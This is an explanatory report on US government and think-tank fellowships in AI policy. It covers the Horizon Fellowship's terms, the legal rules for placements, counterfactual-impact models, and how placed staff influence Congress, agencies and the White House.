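# Government and think-tank placements in AI policy: which has more impact, and whether they are complementary

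## What policy placements are and who runs them

A policy placement is a job or funded fellowship, usually one or two years long, that puts a person with relevant expertise in an organisation that makes policy or tries to influence it, called the host office. In AI policy, the person is often an engineer, scientist or lawyer who knows the technology but has little experience of government. A government placement is in a legislature, a department or agency, or the office of a head of government. A think-tank placement is in a think tank, which is a research institute outside government that aims to inform or change policy.

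Programmes and funders support both kinds of placement, hoping to improve how governments handle frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of the programmes are in Washington, DC, and nearly all the writing comparing the two is American. A person placed in a Senate office may take instructions from the senator's staff while a charity pays their salary.

### Where placed people work

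Congress passes federal laws, sets agencies' budgets and questions the officials who run them. Its staff work either in a senator's or representative's personal office or for a committee, which holds hearings and drafts bills in its subject area. Victoria Houed, a technologist who spent a fellowship in the office of the Speaker of the House, said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* that leadership rank, committee seat and seniority mattered more in Congress than good ideas.

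Federal agencies carry out laws by writing and enforcing regulations, funding research and buying technology. The Department of Commerce is especially relevant to frontier AI because it administers export controls on advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. Political appointees lead the agencies, and career civil servants do most of the work and stay when administrations change.

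The White House coordinates the agencies on the president's behalf. Within it, the National Security Council handles security policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on research and technology, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews agencies' spending plans and draft rules. White House staff also draft executive orders, which direct agencies to act within existing law and which a later president can revoke.

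Think tanks have no legal authority. Their staff publish research, brief officials, draft proposals and convene meetings. Writers usually sort them into three types. Academic think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution, let researchers set their own agendas and raise money from foundations, companies and occasionally governments. Contract think tanks, such as the RAND Corporation, study specific questions for paying government clients. Advocacy think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, start from an agenda and work to get it adopted. Many institutes mix the three. The largest are made up of fairly separate programmes, so a fellow's experience depends heavily on the team.

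### From application to salary: the Horizon Fellowship

The Horizon Fellowship is the most useful example because it offers both kinds of placement. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs it for people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* invited applications for placements starting in 2022 in executive branch offices, congressional offices and think tanks.

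Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, described the problem behind it in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank in 2019, he met candidates who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

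Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's terms for its 2027 cohort. Applicants choose the executive branch, Congress or think tank track. They answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon does not require policy experience. Applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November.

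Training then runs from January to March 2027. It is remote and part-time so that fellows can keep their jobs. It covers memo writing, policy analysis and how the federal government works, and ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet people who work in the field.

Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows decide which host offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps with interview preparation. Most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. Because fellows and hosts choose each other, fellows placed in Congress may differ from those placed in think tanks before they start work.

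Once the placement begins, usually in the summer, Horizon pays the salary and the host office supervises and directs the work. A notice that Rutgers posted for the same cohort lists the White House, the Department of War, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees, House personal offices and prominent think tanks among past hosts. The topics also vary. Zwetsloot's examples from the early cohorts included auditing AI tools for equity and studying biotechnology research in Russia.

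Horizon offers three levels of fellowship for 2027:

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary | Tracks open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tank only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | All three |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more | All three |

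Every fellow also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards a move to Washington. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows, so the main rate has risen by about 24%. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not go much higher because it wanted people who would later accept an ordinary government salary. The restriction on junior fellows matters for any comparison because it means that only Horizon's think-tank group includes its least experienced people.

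Fellows may renew for a second term and can spend it in a different place. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or the executive branch, or the reverse.

The programme is small. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first class, in 2022. By the summer of 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni, or roughly 20 per yearly class. Horizon has also added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced professionals to executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government.

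### Other programmes

TechCongress places people only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years on a House member's staff, where he struggled to find experts on technology questions. He modelled it on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015, according to its own figures in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). Roll Call put the 2026 class at 16. TechCongress's own count is the better one to use, though the difference is too small to matter. AI is only part of its work, and its current focus areas include climate and energy, government services, and how the government funds science.

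The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older scheme, the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, whose alumni directory goes back to 1973. AAAS fellows work in Congress, the executive branch and the courts. Many of those in Congress are paid by partner organisations rather than by AAAS, an arrangement the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight explained in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, which covers the period to 2018. More than 30 partners, such as the American Nuclear Society, select their own fellows, and AAAS helps those fellows find an office. AAAS arranged 26 Senate fellowships in 2017–18.

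The Foundation for American Innovation is itself a think tank. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is the only one of these four programmes with a political label, but the foundation has ties to Horizon. It has hosted Horizon fellows, and the two organisations jointly ran a three-day event in August 2026 for people considering AI policy careers, according to Harvard FAS Career Services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*. Earlier participants had gone on to both organisations' fellowships.

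### How an outside body can pay someone who works in government

A think-tank placement raises no special legal problem, because one private organisation is paying for work at another. A government placement needs a legal basis, which differs between the executive branch and Congress.

The main legal authority for executive-branch placements is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies temporarily exchange staff with state or local governments, universities and certain other organisations. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines those other organisations to include nonprofits that offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments as one of their principal functions. An employee of such a nonprofit may work at a federal agency for up to two years, and the Code allows the agency head to extend the assignment by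 two more.

*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the detailed rules. The agency that wants the person must first certify that the nonprofit qualifies, using the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of nonprofit status. The person must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the nonprofit, so a programme cannot hire a fellow and immediately send them to an agency under the Act. A written agreement must set out each party's obligations before work starts. The nonprofit remains the employer throughout, which allows a body like Horizon to keep paying a salary while an agency directs the work. If that employment ends, the assignment ends automatically.

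White House staff have come in by the same route. Ben Buchanan took leave from a Georgetown professorship to work on AI in the Biden White House. He defended the practice in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, noting that both Biden and Trump had used the authority to hire AI experts.

The text of the Act doesn't support press accounts that apply it to Capitol Hill. The same outlet's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, for example, cites the Act as the authority for paying fellows in Congress. The Act's definition of "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and some legislative-branch bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't list members' offices or House and Senate committees. The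 Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies", but a senator's personal staff would be hard to describe as one.

Fellows in Congress come instead under each chamber's ethics rules. The House bans private support for official work, including free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships and similar programmes that mainly educate the participant and do not give special interests an undue advantage. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that supplies their own office. An office may not give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company pays its scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on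 legislation that would directly benefit the company.

The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *The Senate Code of Official Conduct* (2021) requires anyone from outside government who works full-time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the same code as Senate employees. If an outside body pays the person, their supervisor must report the source and amount of the pay at the start of the placement, every quarter and at the end. The committee also bars fellows from working on issues related to their sponsor's interests, and warns that this may keep a fellow out of some committees or offices altogether. A fellow who served for more than 90 days may not lobby the senator they worked for until a year after leaving.

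POGO found that only half of the 26 AAAS fellows in the Senate in 2017–18 had filed both required forms. The House had no disclosure requirement for fellows. Offices still have a reason to welcome them, since House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015 and a fellow costs them nothing.

The conflict-of-interest rules also affect which organisations can usefully sponsor a fellow. On a strict reading, a group that campaigns for a particular AI bill could not pay someone to work on that bill in the Senate. Horizon takes no policy positions and says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship. Critics of its funding doubt that this is enough.

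### The two questions

The choice between a government placement and a think-tank placement faces both a funder with money for one more fellow and a candidate with offers from each. The first question is which placement would change policy more, compared with what would have happened without it. The second is whether the two kinds are complementary, so that a fellow in a Senate office achieves more by being able to call on capable people at think tanks, and think-tank researchers achieve more because someone in the office can use their work. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since government fellows could have the larger effect on average and still depend on think tanks for the proposals they advance.

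## What it means for one placement to have more impact than another

A placement's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR on an injured person. The bystander seems to have saved a life, but the person is left with permanent spinal damage and would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care. Similarly, a fellow who drafts a mediocre bill does harm if a better drafter would otherwise have had the job.

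### Activity, access and credit

Impact is hard to observe, so people often report activity or access, which are easier to count. Activity means the memos, papers and briefings a person produces, and access means the meetings they attend and the officials who take their calls. A fellow can have plenty of both without changing a decision. *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, makes the same point about organisations that advise donors. An adviser "just happened to be in the room" if the donor would have given the same amount to an equally good charity anyway.

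Most figures on fellowships are of this kind. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, cites Horizon's placement and retention rates and interviews in which fellows said the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge says it is too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. A programme could get perfect scores on all these measures without changing any policy.

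Credit, meaning who gets named as responsible, is different again. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why. Suppose a law needed a think tank's proposal, a Senate staffer's drafting and a committee chair's support, and would have failed without any one of them. The counterfactual impact of each is then the full value of the law, but so is their combined impact. A programme that adds up its fellows' individual impacts can therefore claim more than it achieved.

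Commenters on the post suggested Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit so that the shares add up to the whole. Each of the three people would get a third. That is a reasonable way to divide praise, but using it to decide whether to act can lead to the wrong choice. If one more small contribution would turn a $1 billion project from failure to success, that contribution is worth $1 billion, however many others have already contributed.

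One commenter objected that counting impact in full can draw people into the wrong projects. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two that produce 10 each. If they choose the joint project, each can claim 15, although the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. The original poster replied that a correct calculation would lead Alice to coordinate with Bob and gain the extra 5. That is true in theory, but a funder of Senate fellows and a funder of think-tank researchers could easily both claim full credit for the same law without consulting each other.

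### Replaceability

A person's replaceability is how much of their effect the next-best candidate would have had in the same post. The standard example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Someone else would probably have performed most of them, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is well below 100 lives.

80,000 Hours promoted this argument in its early years and later withdrew the simple version. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) gives several reasons. If the first-choice candidate says no, the employer may not fill the job. The first choice may also be much better than the second. And the person who misses out is free to do something useful elsewhere. The organisation apologised for possibly putting people off jobs where they would have done a lot of good.

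The right comparison for a fellowship also depends on who is deciding. If a candidate turns down a Horizon place, it probably goes to the next applicant, but if a funder declines to pay for an extra place, the host office carries on with the staff it has. So the same fellow can seem fairly replaceable from their own point of view and much less so from the funder's.

### A simple model

The following formula puts these ideas together:

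Impact = number of decisions reached × value at stake in each × (change in the chance of the better outcome with this person − change with the next-best candidate) × share of the change that lasts

A placement reaches a decision if the person's work has some bearing on it. The decision might be about a clause in a defence bill or the threshold in an export-control rule. A congressional fellow may cover a dozen subjects but contribute to only one or two decisions about frontier AI, while a think-tank paper can reach many offices.

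The value at stake in a decision is the difference between its better and worse outcomes. Any unit works as long as it is the same for both placements.

The term in brackets is the person's advantage over a replacement. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) argues that congressional staff appear to have substantial effects of their own on members' productivity and policy preferences. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used House data from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs and the newest members, so the size of the effect depends on the office. *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (80,000 Hours) advises that technical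 expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. If so, an engineer's advantage over a generalist will often be smaller in Congress.

The last term accounts for reversals. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide first published in November 2025, describes how the Biden administration expanded restrictions on particular Chinese firms into broad controls on advanced chips, and Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025. Anyone who helped design the parts Trump removed affected policy for a few years, and the model should count only those years.

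The formula treats each placement separately, so it leaves out the possibility that a government fellow's effect depends on how many capable think-tank researchers there are, and vice versa.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers below are invented. The lasting share is 1 throughout, meaning that nothing is later reversed.

| | Staffer | Researcher | Researcher on a topic nobody else would study |
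|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reached | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Value at stake in each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Change with this person | 2 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Change with a replacement | 1.5 points | 0.08 points | 0 |
| Impact | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The staffer's impact is 1 × 100 × (0.02 − 0.015), or 0.5, slightly more than the researcher's, which is 20 × 100 × (0.001 − 0.0008), or 0.4. If nobody else would have studied the researcher's topic, the replacement's effect is zero and the researcher's impact rises to 20 × 100 × 0.001, or 2.0, four times the staffer's.

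The staffer and the researcher both score 2.0 before we subtract what their replacements would have achieved. Their final scores differ only because a replacement would have achieved 75% of the staffer's effect and 80% of the researcher's. If the replacement researcher's figure were 0.075 points instead of 0.08, the two placements would tie. Nobody can estimate a real person's influence to within 0.005 of a percentage point, so a gap this small is not a good reason to prefer one placement over the other.

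A funder would also find the two posts tied at 2.0 if both would otherwise be empty and nobody else would do the work. A candidate deciding which offer to accept and a funder deciding which post to create could therefore reach different conclusions from the same numbers.

### Comparisons that give different answers

"More impact" can mean several things, and the ranking can change with the meaning.

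The average effect of existing placements may be a poor guide to the effect of one more. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* defines marginal impact as the impact of an additional dollar, and notes that it falls after a certain point. The first AI specialist on a committee's staff might change how it handles every AI bill, while the fifth mostly shares the work. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) divides the government's discretionary budget by the number of officials and gets about $700,000 a year per federal employee and $425 million per political appointee. (These figures imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion, although the article gives $1.2 trillion.) The article warns that this method counts the same money several times, since an appointee and everyone below them can't all control it. Even a correct average wouldn't show what a new employee adds, because hiring one doesn't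 give the government another $700,000 to spend.

Evidence about experienced staff has a similar limit. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2020) reported that legislators generally benefit from very experienced individual staffers, not from large staffs. A new fellow adds to an office's staff but usually has little experience of Congress, so findings about experienced staffers may not apply to fellows.

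Impact per person can also differ from impact per dollar. Horizon's ordinary fellows earn the same on every track, so the two rankings agree for them. But if the researcher in the worked example were a junior fellow earning $78,000 and the staffer earned $130,000, each $100,000 of salary would buy about 0.51 units of impact from the researcher and 0.38 from the staffer, so the researcher would rank higher per dollar. The right measure depends on what is scarce. A funder with more money than good candidates should care about impact per person. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on preparing for advanced AI, predicts that skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027.

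The effect during a placement may be small compared with its effect over a whole career. The best evidence on careers is the Harvard People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, which used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four US fellowship programmes to compare fellows with finalists who didn't take part. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Horizon's report that over 90% of its alumni went on to policy and government jobs is weaker evidence because it has no such comparison, and some of those people would have entered policy anyway. But all four programmes in the Harvard study were in the public sector, so it doesn't show whether think-tank placements have a similar effect.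 It also measures where people work rather than what they change.

When success is rare, the typical result can be very different from the average. Suppose that 99 of 100 researchers change nothing and one achieves 40 units. Their average is 0.4, as in the worked example, but the typical researcher achieves zero. If Horizon sent a whole yearly class of about 20 people to think tanks with those odds, an evaluation of the class would find no success about four times in five. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, said in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours that most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments implement their policies. Funders who practice hits-based giving, which means accepting a high chance of failure for a small chance of a very large success, should compare averages. A candidate who would find ten years without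 a visible result unbearable might reasonably care about the typical case as well.

Finally, a large influence can be harmful. Crosson and colleagues measured how much legislation members advanced, not whether it was good. In the model, a person who makes the worse outcome more likely has negative impact, but deciding which outcome is worse requires a judgment. Two people who disagree about whether the US regulates AI too little or too much could agree on how much influence a fellow had and still disagree about whether the impact was positive or negative. Founders Pledge argues that technical knowledge protects against both over-regulation and under-regulation. That seems right for technical mistakes, such as a definition that covers the wrong models, but less so for disputes about how much risk to accept.

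### Three hard cases

Preventing a bad policy counts as impact even if it leaves no public trace. Suppose a staffer persuades a committee to delete a clause that would have exempted dangerous AI models from testing. The final law doesn't show this work, and nobody outside the committee hears about it. If the clause had a 10% chance of becoming law, the staffer made the better outcome 10 points more likely, less whatever a replacement would have done. The calculation has to allow for everyone who might have caught the problem later, including other committees and the other chamber. Such cases may be common. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things happening and more often prevented unintentionally harmful policies. 80,000 Hours didn't verify these accounts, and people are biased when they judge the harm they believe they prevented.

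Congress may adopt a researcher's proposal five years after it was published, when an accident opens a policy window, a short period in which a previously impossible change becomes possible. That impact belongs to the original placement even if the researcher has since changed jobs, and an evaluation that stopped at the end of the fellowship would miss it. But somebody else could also have had the same idea in those five years. The paper made no difference to the law if another institute would have published an equally good proposal in year three, but it may have made nearly all the difference if the other proposal would have appeared in year six, after the window closed.

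A fellow at the Department of Commerce drafts a rule that the department had already decided to issue. The fellow has no impact on whether the rule exists, but may still have improved a threshold or a definition. In that case, the model should use that smaller decision and its smaller value. The post on agents acting in concert warns that the comparison should include what other people would have done if the person hadn't acted, which may differ from what they actually did. Without the fellow, the department might have moved a colleague from another rule. The fellow's impact then includes whatever that colleague achieved by staying on the other rule.

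### Career capital and when the important decisions will come

Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and knowledge that a person gains from a job and can use later. In the model, it lets someone reach more decisions in later jobs, or affect each one more. A guide from 80,000 Hours rates Congress highly on this measure, and says that three years as a congressional staffer often signals more practical policy knowledge than three years at a think tank. It also warns that a congressional intern won't get to specialise in AI and will probably spend much of the time answering phones. People in some placements therefore give up impact now for impact later, which is only worthwhile if important decisions remain to be made.

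*Timelines to what?*, a post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, compares starting work immediately with first taking a two-year master's degree from January 2027. In its example, the degree makes a person 40% more effective until 2036 and makes no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033 and nothing afterwards counts, the two options have equal impact. Starting immediately gives seven years of work, and taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven.

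The post then replaces the single date with a distribution of when the most important decisions will happen, based on the views of AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. About 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. The degree now scores higher, by 63 to 60, leaving out the period after 2036, when both options are equal. But the post also argues that one person's work has more effect if decisive AI comes early, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be clearer which companies and leaders matter. The post's guess is that work before 2029 is three times as effective as work in 2029–36. With that adjustment, starting work immediately comes out well ahead.

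The post says its threefold figure could be totally wrong, since it comes from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a figure that high. Given the spread of decisions above, the two options tie if early work is only 1.2 times as effective.

Forethought disputes the general claim that people should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early. It argues that more time would let the field grow and understand the problem better, and estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI fully automated AI research by 2035 instead of 2027, provided humanity avoided an AI takeover. It thinks researchers and policymakers who can contribute immediately should probably focus on early scenarios, while funders have more impact by focusing on somewhat later ones. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. If the key decisions are three to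 five years away, it recommends focusing on AI sooner, through fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress or shorter degrees. It still thinks some career capital is worth building unless a person is very confident that human-level AI will arrive by about 2027.

Most of Horizon's 2027 fellows will start work that summer and finish their first year in mid-2028. Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by September 2028. If that happens, a fellow who chose a placement mainly for its contacts would have only a few months to use them before AI research was automated. A placement that dealt with frontier AI from the first week would have been better, whether in a Senate office or a think tank.

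## How people placed inside government influence AI policy

Junior and mid-level people in government have almost no formal power, the legal authority to make and enforce laws and rules or spend public money. Elected legislators, the president and senior officials hold that authority. People placed in government mostly rely on informal power, meaning influence over those who hold formal power. For example, they might write the first draft of a clause, choose the facts for a memo or spot a mistake before a deadline.

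Suppose a fellow thinks companies should have to tell the government when their frontier models cause serious security incidents. What the fellow can do about it depends on whether they work in Congress, an agency or the White House.

### In Congress

The fellow starts by briefing the member. In a typical House office, a legislative director supervises the aides who work on bills and reports to a chief of staff, so the fellow's memo usually goes through at least one of them. The fellow chooses which facts to include, which experts to call and which option to recommend. They can also stop a lobbyist's weak proposal by advising against it before the member sees it. But the member decides whether the office takes up the issue.

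There is some experimental evidence that briefings work. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, briefed state legislators on pending bills and found that they cosponsored more of those bills. Their office mates changed their behaviour too, he reports in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*. Cosponsoring a bill is a small commitment, though, and state legislators have far fewer staff than members of Congress, so they may be easier to influence with a good briefing.

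If the member agrees, the fellow describes the policy to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn it into legal text. The lawyers send back a draft with questions, such as which companies have to report, what counts as a serious incident, and which agency should be told about it. The fellow usually proposes the answers. Technical knowledge is especially useful here, because a careless definition could leave out the most dangerous models. The fellow may already have a draft to work from. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), a study of House staff, points out that lobbyists sometimes give congressional staff complete bills.

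The next step is to find cosponsors, the members who formally put their names to the bill. The fellow does most of this by emailing and meeting staff in other offices. A cosponsor from the other party is often the most valuable and may want changes in return. The fellow can suggest a compromise, but the member has to approve anything that changes what the bill does. An aide in the other office can block the deal by never recommending it to their boss.

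Most bills never get past committee. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. Committee staff take over most of the negotiation and often write a new version that replaces the original text. A fellow on the chair's staff may draft part of that version or recommend rejecting an amendment. A fellow in a personal office can write an amendment for their member and try to persuade the committee's staff to accept it.

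Even a bill that gets through committee is unlikely to pass on its own. 80,000 Hours says most policy changes have to be attached to bills that Congress must pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy every year. The Armed Services Committees write the main text, and the fellow rewrites the incident-reporting bill as an amendment. In the House, the Rules Committee decides which amendments get a floor vote. In the Senate, leaders usually put uncontroversial amendments into a package that needs every senator's consent, so one senator can keep an amendment out. The committee that normally handles commercial technology will also expect to be consulted. A fellow on that committee may be the first to read the amendment, and if they advise the committee to object, that can be enough to stop it.

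Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a final text, and their staff do much of the work. The negotiators can drop the provision without a public vote, and the fellow who wrote it may have no part in the discussion.

The defence bill's timetable is awkward for some fellows. The Armed Services Committees usually mark it up between May and July, and Congress usually passes it in December. A Horizon fellow who arrives in late summer has missed that year's markup and may leave soon after the next one. TechCongress fellows start in January, so they can follow one bill from start to finish.

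Fellows also work on more than new bills. Houed helped write an antitrust report on digital markets while in the Speaker's office. Lars Erik Schonander, another TechCongress fellow whom Roll Call interviewed, spent his year with the Senate Small Business Committee, helping draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme. Fellows may also write questions for hearings or letters to agencies. If an agency already has the authority to collect incident reports but doesn't, a committee chair could write to ask why, which could be quicker than passing a new law.

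### In a federal agency

An agency can demand incident reports only if an existing law allows it to, so the agency's lawyers can stop a reporting rule before anyone drafts it. If they think the law allows it, the rule goes through four main steps.

| Step | What happens | What a junior or mid-level official can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Lawyers, economists and technical staff write the rule and the reasons for it | Propose definitions, thresholds and exceptions, and often settle minor ones |
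| Clearance | Agency leaders approve the draft, then the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules and asks other agencies for comments | Answer objections, or write one for another agency if its leaders agree |
| Publication | The agency publishes a proposal, collects public comments and issues a final rule | Read the comments, recommend changes and draft the agency's replies |
| Enforcement | Inspectors, licensing officers and lawyers apply the rule | Handle routine cases and recommend which serious ones to pursue |

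Getting a rule cleared can take up a large part of a fellowship. The Office of Management and Budget normally has up to 90 days to review a rule, and can take longer. Many rules need more than a year to go from first draft to final version, so a one-year fellow will often work on only part of the process. For example, a fellow who drafts a good definition may have left before another agency asks to remove it.

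Export controls can change faster because the Department of Commerce doesn't have to ask for public comments first, although it normally consults the Departments of State, War and Energy. A technical specialist at Commerce may see a threshold they proposed take effect during their placement, but outsiders have less chance to catch a mistake before it does.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops technical standards more openly, through workshops and public drafts. An engineer can have a lot of say in how a standard defines an incident or measures a model's capabilities, because many of the arguments are technical. But most NIST standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a government contract requires companies to follow them.

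### In the White House

80,000 Hours says that about 2,000 White House staff oversee an executive branch of roughly three million people. These staff rely on agencies to carry out almost everything they want done.

The president and a few senior advisers set the agenda. In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio and a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). A junior member of such a task force could draft a recommendation on incident reporting, but its leaders would decide whether to include it. With a deadline that short, a ready-to-use proposal has a clear advantage over one that needs months of research. Horizon's 2027 fellows will arrive several months too late to help with the task force's report.

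An executive order might tell the Department of Commerce to propose an incident-reporting rule within 180 days. The first drafter often suggests the lead agency, the deadline and the definitions. The verb matters too, because an agency told to "consider" a rule can decide against one. Other agencies then comment on the draft, and Department of Justice lawyers check that it is legal. Objections from either can weaken or remove a clause before the president signs.

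White House staff also coordinate agencies that disagree. On security questions, the National Security Council first brings together working-level officials. Disputes they can't settle go to the agencies' deputy heads and then to cabinet members. A mid-level staffer can influence who attends the early meetings and which options go into the paper for the next level. The staffer can't order an agency to change its position, but cabinet members are unlikely to choose an option they haven't been shown.

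### Why the exact job matters

As a rule of thumb for Congress, 80,000 Hours ranks Senate offices above House offices, committees above personal offices and the majority party above the minority. A senator is one of 100 members, compared with 435 in the House, and can slow down or block legislation alone. Senators also have larger and more specialised staffs. Committees decide which bills move forward, and the majority party chooses their chairs.

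Chairing a committee makes House members much more effective at advancing legislation. Crosson and colleagues scored members on how far their bills progress and how important those bills are. The average member scores 1, and the average committee chair scores 4.66. Much of the gap comes from the position itself, since members' scores roughly quadrupled when they became chairs.

A fellow may sometimes have more influence in a less powerful office. On a committee, they may only assist an experienced technology lawyer, while in a personal office they may lead the member's work on AI from the start. Minority staff can also have influence when a bill needs votes from both parties or when a senator is willing to block something. Candidates should find out who would assign their work and whether the member already plans to act on AI.

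In the executive branch, the main difference is between political appointees and career officials. The president or the president's team chooses the roughly 4,000 appointees to carry out the administration's agenda. Appointees are more likely to have direct access to an agency's leaders and the authority to approve a draft. Career officials know the agency's procedures and can keep working on a rule for years. Fellows usually do the same kind of work as career officials, but without their job security or long experience.

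### Limits on what a placed person can do

The most important limit on their influence is the duty to serve their employer's aims. A fellow may think incident reporting is urgent, but if their senator opposes new rules for AI companies, the fellow may have to write a speech against it. They can argue in private, suggest a voluntary version or ask for other work, and if none of that is acceptable, they can leave. They shouldn't secretly work against the senator they agreed to serve. White House staff, including nonpartisan career officials, are also expected to advance the administration's policies, even if they disagree with them.

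Staff have more influence when their boss doesn't already have a firm view. Kao and Ji found that House members themselves explained most of the differences in the content of their bills on the main left–right divide, while staff explained about 80% of the differences on less partisan issues. This is encouraging for staff working on technical AI questions with no clear party line, but the estimate covers many subjects and could be too high for AI. It would also apply less if AI became more partisan.

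Time is another problem, because an urgent vote on an unrelated subject can take up a week that a congressional aide had set aside for AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has described similar sudden changes of pace there. A fellow may also need a security clearance, which can take from months to over a year. Without one, they may spend much of a one-year placement unable to read the most relevant documents or attend meetings about them.

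Secrecy also makes it harder to get outside help. A fellow usually can't send a confidential draft to a friend at an AI company and ask whether a definition in it makes sense. Secrecy also means that a funder may have to rely on the fellow's or a supervisor's account of who changed what.

### Studies of congressional staff

Several studies have measured how much staff affect what House members get done. Two of the main ones use House payment records, which wouldn't normally show a fellow whose salary comes from Horizon or TechCongress. None of the studies below measures fellows separately, and all cover legislation in general.

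Crosson and colleagues tested whether members had higher scores in the two-year Congresses when their legislative aides had more combined experience working in Congress. Comparing each member with themselves removes permanent differences between members, such as how much they care about passing laws. For the average member, the staff's combined experience made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.11). For committee chairs, five more years of combined experience was associated with a score about 14% higher.

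The experience of the most experienced aide mattered more. Five more years of experience for that aide were associated with a score 17% higher across all members and 36% higher for chairs. Spending more on legislative staff made no detectable difference.

This is reasonable evidence that experience helps, but not proof, because a member who becomes more ambitious might both keep a good aide and introduce better bills. The result for first-term members is less convincing. Five more years of combined staff experience went with a score about 11% higher, but the researchers had to compare different first-term members with each other, and the more determined ones may have hired the more experienced aides.

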